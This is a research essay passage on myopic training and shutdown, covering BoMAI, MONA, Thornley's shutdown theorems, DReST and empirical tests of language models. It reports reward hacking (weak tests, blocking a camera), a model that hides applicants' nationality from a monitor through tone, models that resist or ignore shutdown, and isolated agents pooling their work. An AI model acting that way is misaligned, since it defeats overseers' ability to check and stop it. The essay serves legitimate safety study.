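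A myopic agent might still cooperate, because its time horizon doesn't determine how it reasons about its copies. Suppose a different copy makes each choice. An agent that knows its predecessor ran the same program may conclude that they both make the same choice. It then compares 0 for cooperating with −0.5 for defecting, and cooperates purely for its own immediate reward. But an agent defects if it considers only the effects of its choice, because its predecessor has already chosen.

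An agent has less reason to cooperate with other runs if it can see what its predecessor did, because it can then take the benefits and do nothing for its successor. Designers can also make cooperation harder by using a different model for each run and erasing anything one run could leave for the next, but this also prevents useful work from building up from day to day.

Copies that run at the same time can return each other's help before the deadline, so they don't need this unusual reasoning to cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI evaluation agents that were meant to be isolated pooled their work, and that some put their own task at risk by doing so.

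### Short training and long-term goals

Developers can train a model on short episodes, but they don't directly choose what it ends up caring about. Carlsmith distinguishes models whose goals end with the episode from models whose goals extend beyond it. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode might report another AI's long-term plan to seize power if that earned it more reward. A model with longer-term goals could get the same rewards in training by behaving well until it had a better opportunity to pursue those goals, and Carlsmith calls a model that does this a schemer.

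The period over which a model optimizes can also become longer without anyone intending it. If developers sometimes go back and correct the rewards they gave in earlier episodes, a model might learn the goal of keeping its recorded reward from ever changing. It would then have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely to protect that record, even though the episode lasted only an hour.

Krueger and colleagues used their game to test whether a short training horizon produces short-sighted behaviour. Programs trained with γ = 0 and an ordinary learning algorithm almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. With large populations, programs often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from its immediate reward, but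 selection favoured programs that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

Something similar could happen when a company trains several versions of an agent on short tasks and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue over a month. The learning algorithm optimizes for results within one task, but the company selects for results over a month.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced lasting cooperation in three of five runs with γ = 0, without a separate selection process. The program tended to repeat its choices, so its estimate for cooperating came mostly from rounds after it had cooperated, and its estimate for defecting came mostly from rounds after it had defected. This made cooperation look better than it was for an agent maximizing only the next reward.

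As a remedy, the researchers moved the programs between copies of the game after every turn, so that a different program received the benefit of cooperating. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in some small populations. In a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed the users' interests more, and moving the programs around did not prevent this.

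Developers can also give a finished model the "honest test" Carlsmith suggests, which offers it a real reward within the episode for behaving badly. A model that cares only about reward in the episode should accept. For example, an agent that halves the value of a reward for every hour of delay values a reward of a trillion in two days at about 0.004, so it would rather take a reward of 1 now than hide its intentions for the later one.

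A refusal is harder to interpret, because a well-behaved model and a schemer might both refuse. The model may also distrust the offer if people have deceived it in earlier tests. If developers train a model not to accept such offers, they may teach it to be more careful about revealing what it wants.

### BoMAI, an agent in a sealed room

A short horizon would be safer if the agent couldn't affect the outside world until its reward was final. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) used this principle to design a theoretical agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

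BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 for any remaining steps. There is also a time limit.

BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the operator leaves the room. By then the episode's rewards are final, so power outside the room can't increase them, no matter how much BoMAI could gain or how quickly. A deadline alone doesn't ensure this, because an agent connected to the internet can use outside power before its deadline.

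The argument also requires BoMAI to believe that outside power is useless to it. BoMAI learns how the world works from experience, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer finally stores. It could then try to trick the operator into having someone change that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits past experience just as well as the correct one.

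Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that ignores changes outside the room until the episode is over should need less memory than one that tracks them. The initial weight of a theory that uses *ℓ* units of memory during an episode is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a theory that needs ten more units of memory starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The smaller β is, the stronger the preference for theories that use little memory.

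The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate theory that gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues support this last assumption with some evidence that successful learning programs use more memory in larger environments. But that evidence comes from ordinary learning programs, so it only weakly supports a claim about theories of the whole world.

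Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually stops having outside ambitions, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes so that it can learn. The safety result does not guarantee how BoMAI behaves before its outside ambitions stop. They expect that long before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will have learned that opening the door ends its rewards, but their argument for this is informal.

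BoMAI is also indifferent to what happens after the operator leaves the room. It has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, and an operator who acts on a wrong one could cause harm. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier proposal. They also consider whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside the room, but they think the threat would hardly be credible, because BoMAI could act there only through the operator, who could decline to act.

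Nobody can build BoMAI as described. It would have to consider an enormous number of theories, each simulating the world, to ensure that the true one is among them. The researchers describe the algorithm as "not remotely tractable", and a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still calls it impractical.

The proof also doesn't apply to a neural network in the same room. BoMAI explicitly calculates which actions maximise reward in the episode, whereas a trained network may have goals that extend beyond it. And the sealed room rules out most of what people now use agents for, such as browsing websites, sending messages and changing software that other people rely on.

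### MONA and approval from an overseer

An agent trained to care only about its next step would be useless for long tasks if nothing rewarded it for setting up later steps. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use an overseer to provide that reward. After each action, the overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task and immediately rewards the agent based on that estimate.

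Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step *i* to maximise

r(i) + γ · r(i + 1) + γ² · r(i + 2) + …

where r(i) is the reward at that step. MONA trains it to maximise

r(i) + A(i)

where A(i) is the overseer's approval. This is the same as setting γ to 0 and adding the approval to the immediate reward. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps.

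MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in an unintended way by combining steps that wouldn't work separately. For example, an agent could write easy tests for a program and then write a bad program that passes them. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit at the first step for making the second one easier. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

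### The three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. They gave both methods the same rewards within each environment, so the difference in results came from how far into the future each method optimized reward.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. For instance, tests for a function that recognises even numbers could use only even numbers, so a program that always answered yes would pass. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write such tests. It earned a higher reward than the MONA model during training, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a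 bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to show much improvement.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

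The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hid the applicant's nationality in its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model's performance did not change and was about as good as it could be without that information.

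The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality without mentioning it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. This takes more steps but earns nearly twice the reward. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. In a version using a neural network, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases with ordinary reinforcement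 learning and in none with MONA.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large errors they found a horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera. They describe a version of MONA with such an intermediate horizon, which counts the rewards over the next *M* steps and then adds the overseer's approval. In general, a longer horizon makes the agent more capable but gives it more opportunities for multi-step hacking.

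### What the overseer must not see

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on how the agent's actions turn out. In another test with the loan applications, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each rewritten text, and they based the approval on that decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, this time to influence the copy. It still looked only one step ahead, but the approval now rewarded it for the results of the later step.

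Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for overseers to produce the approval. In the most cautious, they ask whether an action would help them complete the task themselves. In a less restrictive one, they judge how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. At the other extreme, they wait for the final result and base the approval on that, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

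Better predictions do not always make oversight safer. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict that the agent would earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve the rewritten text without knowing why the traders rated it highly.

Approval can also cover harm that comes after the agent's deadline, or helpers that it leaves running, but only if the overseer thinks of them. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could write a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, which could severely restrict an agent that writes a large program or sends instructions to many helpers in one step.

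### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it would work. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Missing such a move is purely a loss in Go, because the rules determine exactly who wins. But when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, a strategy nobody understands may be either brilliant or a way of cheating.

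For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually detect and correct. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, but warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving well. They think MONA may become necessary for much more capable systems. They also point out that MONA only removes an incentive created by training, so a model could still pursue long-term goals it acquired in some other way.

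A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, lists MONA among methods for dealing with deception by agents. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied MONA with a trained program as the overseer. The original Camera Dropbox experiments derived the overseer's approval from a policy already known to behave as intended, which developers wouldn't have for a new task. Heath instead trained one program to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

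| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with the original approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released. Heath trained the agent in the last row for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the 0% doesn't show that a learned overseer prevents hacking. With longer training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour or learn to block the camera.

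## Patience and resistance to shutdown

Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, but an impatient agent loses less by being switched off. However, an agent needs some patience to be useful, and Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that a more patient agent is willing to sacrifice more to influence its own shutdown.

### When an agent has a reason to interfere

The shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The problem arises only for agents that can interfere with shutdown, for instance by copying themselves to another server or misleading the person at the button.

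In Thornley's First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The agent tries to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, and tries to cause one if it prefers what will happen with the button pressed. Thornley assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a better chance of an outcome it likes, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Thornley also assumes that the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which others are available, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), and that it is indifferent to moving probability between two equally good prospects.

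The Second Theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have a preference between an outcome with an early shutdown and one with a late shutdown. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from zero to five before either an early or a late shutdown. For any given shutdown time, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two with a late one, it must prefer four facts with an early shutdown to two with a late one. Each late outcome can therefore tie with at most one early outcome, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs. This result assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, independent of what other options are available, and complete, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

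Tampering with a shutdown button usually takes time and computing power, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem addresses this possibility.

### Why a patient agent will pay more

The Third Theorem keeps the three conditions of the second and adds two. The agent must regard two histories as equally good if it achieves its goals to the same extent at every step and shuts down at the same time. It must also be patient, at least in some cases. Write (*i*, *j*) for a history in which the agent achieves *i* at an earlier step and *j* at a later one. Patience means that for some positive amount *e* and some multiples *k* and *l*, the agent

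- prefers (i − e, j + ke) to (i, j), and
- prefers (i, j) to (i + e, j − le).

The agent will give up *e* now for a large enough gain later, and it will turn down an extra *e* now to avoid a large enough loss later.

In (*i*, shutdown), someone presses the button before the later step. By completeness, the agent either prefers one of (*i*, *j*) and (*i*, shutdown) or is indifferent between them. If it prefers (*i*, *j*) or is indifferent, it also prefers (*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*) to (*i*, shutdown), so it will sacrifice *e* now to prevent the shutdown and get the later reward. If it prefers (*i*, shutdown), it also prefers (*i*, shutdown) to (*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*), so it will forgo *e* now to make sure the shutdown happens.

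When an agent is more patient, *k* and *l* can be smaller, so the sacrifice *e* is larger for a given later gain or loss. If the agent discounts exponentially and ten steps separate the earlier and later rewards, *k* must be above 2.9 at γ = 0.9 but only above 1.1 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 no value of *k* is large enough, so the theorem doesn't apply. Thornley expects an agent with so little patience to be nearly useless, although in MONA an overseer's approval can partly make up for the missing patience.

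A simpler example, which is not Thornley's own, shows how much patience can matter. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step and people plan to shut it down after ten steps. If it prevents this, it will go on earning 1 a step forever. The rewards it would save are worth

γ^10/(1 − γ)

to it now, and that is the most it would give up to prevent the shutdown.

| Discount factor | Most it would give up ten steps before shutdown | Most it would give up one step before |
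|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.002 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 3.5 | 9 |
| γ = 0.99 | 90 | 99 |

With γ = 0.9, the agent would give up its first four rewards to stay on. With γ = 0.99, it would give up all ten and still gain much more than it lost.

The last column shows a weakness of impatience as a safeguard. An agent that would make almost no effort to prevent a shutdown ten steps away may resist one that is imminent. If tampering requires giving up some reward, discounting also gives the agent a reason to put it off until the last moment, so good behaviour early in a run is weak evidence of what the agent will do later.

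An agent that doesn't discount but ignores all reward after a deadline at step 10 would give up nothing to prevent a shutdown at step 10. If the deadline were at step 15, it would give up at most 5 steps of reward to prevent the same shutdown. But people mainly need a shutdown button for emergencies, which can happen long before the deadline. An agent with a deadline at step 100 would lose 97 steps of reward if someone shut it down at step 3.

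Thornley thinks training impatient agents is promising, but notes that agents become less useful as they become less patient. For the approach to work, the agent must also expect to lose more by tampering with the shutdown button than by being shut down, in every situation it meets. Developers could increase the loss from tampering by training the agent to dislike it. Thornley doubts this would be enough, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods it met in training, and a powerful agent has many others, such as making a decoy button or getting another agent to help. A large enough gain could also outweigh the dislike.

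### Removing preferences about length

Developers could try to make an agent neutral about how long its run lasts, instead of making it care less about the future. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* proposes giving an agent preferences only between histories of equal length. Such an agent would prefer a history with five facts to one with four if both ended at the same time, but would have no preference between a short history and a long one, however many facts each contained.

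This lack of preference violates completeness, so the Second and Third Theorems no longer apply. Philosophers call it a preferential gap, and it differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes with $3 in each will choose whichever gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown may still be undecided after one of the jobs offers slightly more pay. An agent with preferential gaps between histories of different lengths chooses a length at random and then reliably picks the best history of that length.

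Thornley argues that such an agent, if it is otherwise competent, will never give anything up to change the probability of an early or late shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that is summarising a legal case and can spend some of its time on a script that makes a late shutdown more likely.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
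|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent compares the scores for each shutdown time separately, finds that writing the script would lower both, and keeps working instead. Its developers can make it as patient as they like, because it still plans ahead for each possible run length.

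For the same reason, neutrality doesn't stop an agent from gathering resources. If extra computing power would raise the score whether shutdown came early or late, a neutral agent would want it. Discussing their work, Cullen and colleagues concede that such an agent might also create helper agents for this reason. They expect exact copies of the agent to be neutral too, and think the agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing.

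### Training for neutrality

The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), puts the agent through a series of runs. It divides the agent's score in each run by the highest score possible for the length the agent chose, so a long run earns no more than a short one. Each time the agent chooses a length, the reward for choosing it again shrinks by a constant factor relative to the reward for other lengths. If the factor is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run three more times than the short one, choosing it again earns only 73% as much as an equally good short run. The discount is for repetition, not delay. Because the agent can't tell the runs apart, it does best by choosing the length at random.

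Cullen and colleagues tested this on small grids where an agent collects coins and can step on a button that delays its shutdown. They scored neutrality from 0, if the agent always chooses the same length, to 1, if it chooses both lengths equally often. They measured usefulness by dividing the agent's score by the best possible score for the length it chose. The table shows results for two learning algorithms on grids the agents had not seen.

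| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time. The ordinary agents scored higher on the grids they had trained on, so the researchers suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from learning those grids too closely.

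The team also trained four open language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In each training question, the model chose when it would be shut down and whether to deliver its better or worse work. After DReST training, neutrality on new kinds of task was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training, and the models nearly always delivered the better work.

The harder test was whether this carried over to questions that did not appear in training, such as the one about the legal case. The next table shows the share of answers in which a model gave something up to delay its shutdown. In the last two columns, the delay would raise the expected score only slightly.

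| Model | Ordinary training | DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved all four models in the intended direction, but on the main test they still gave something up to influence the shutdown most of the time. The training did not just make their answers random, since they still influenced the shutdown in at least 95% of cases where doing so improved the score for one length without lowering it for the other. These results come from a rerun in October 2026, after the team found that the order of the options had partly driven its earlier language-model results. The models were answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, and their answers may not predict what an agent does when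 it faces a real one.

### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a longer run is often better and that an agent should be able to act on that. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run. A perfectly neutral agent chooses it half the time and collects 51 coins on average, yet it still scores as perfectly useful on the researchers' measure, because it always does as well as it can in the time it has chosen. The neutral agent's average loss relative to the ordinary agent grows without limit as the long run offers more coins.

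Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They hope neutral agents will still do well in practice, where an agent often can't choose its shutdown time and only has to act well however long it runs. Thornley has given a theoretical argument that they will, and the team plans to test it. Neutrality gives clear guidance when one plan is at least as good as the others for every possible shutdown time, but not when one plan is better for an early shutdown and another for a late one.

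DReST also conflicts with stopping rules. Cullen and colleagues suggest that companies let agents affect the length of a run by ending it or asking for more time, and then train them with DReST. An agent that learned to make those choices at random would learn to ignore whether further work was worthwhile. Developers would need to separate the decision to hand over a result from the decision to end the run.

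### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would prevent it from shutting down until it had done something useful, so it would do the work in order to be shut down.

Such an agent has no reason to keep checking its work forever, because it can't check anything after it has shut down. Goldstein and Robinson note that a deadline may not end the checking if the agent is unsure what time it is. The goal can also serve as a tripwire. If developers worry that an agent will learn to hack, they can put its shutdown button in a safe with an electronic lock. An agent that learns to break the lock will then switch itself off.

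The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. It could produce disturbing pictures instead of the cute ones its user wanted, or threaten something worse. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could then start again with a better design. For example, they could respond to misbehaviour by slowly reducing the agent's computing power until it is still running but can do almost nothing. This answers the objection if the first attempt does little harm, but a capable agent might decide that doing something very harmful is the quickest way to be switched off.

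An agent that seeks shutdown may misbehave to provoke it, and impatience strengthens that incentive. Suppose an honest task takes 100 steps and ends in shutdown, while provoking a shutdown takes five. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, shutdown is worth 0.37 to the agent if it does the task and 0.95 if it misbehaves. Without discounting, both are worth 1, provided that each is certain to work. A discount rate that makes an ordinary agent easier to switch off would therefore make a shutdown-seeking agent more likely to misbehave.

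### How language models respond to shutdown

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs. When the user told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown had priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

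Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, investigated the cause in a similar test. Under its stricter measure, a model complied only if it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 7% of 1,000 runs. When told in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. Its reasoning in the remaining runs showed that it was trying to finish the problems or save its progress. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took precedence and told the model to keep requesting problems, it complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. All three still complied when the researchers added that a newer model would replace them.

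The researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive does. A commenter on their post objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what theories of instrumental goals predict, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs this motive. The two views are compatible. In Thornley's theorems, an agent resists shutdown because of what it could still achieve, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

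Newer models usually stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of unfinished programming and computer tasks and let seven models check whether each request was genuine. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of tests. The table shows the set with the highest rate and a separate test in which the researchers hid fake stop requests in files the models read.

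| Model | Failed to stop, could check the request | Failed to stop, could not check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

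Many failures in the second column may reflect sensible caution, since an agent that obeys every stop message is easy to sabotage. But some models confirmed that a stop request was genuine and continued anyway, often to finish or submit their work. In most failures, the model just kept working, which is much milder than disabling a shutdown script.

One of the requests told the model that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop immediately. When models couldn't check the requests, they ignored this one more than any other, in 21% of tests on one set of tasks and 31% on another. Kimi K3 responded to one such request by writing that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. An agent may treat a limit as a reason to hurry, even when it is told to stop.

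### From resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this is far from showing that an agent would resist while causing a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues' task involved no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from one model.

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorems need further assumptions to support this conclusion. The First Theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to obey it. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Predicting a catastrophe would require assuming that the agent badly misunderstands the request or cares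 very little about people. Thornley's argument that perfect obedience is hard to achieve doesn't establish either assumption.

The theorems can still be useful to a designer who doesn't know what an agent has learned to care about. Thorstad's reply relies on the agent giving enough weight to human wishes, whereas Cullen and colleagues intend neutrality as a safeguard in case training fails to produce such an agent. Neutrality would help only if it is easier to instil reliably than concern for people. Thornley thinks it is, because developers can easily observe how long a run lasts and reward the agent accordingly, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared the two.
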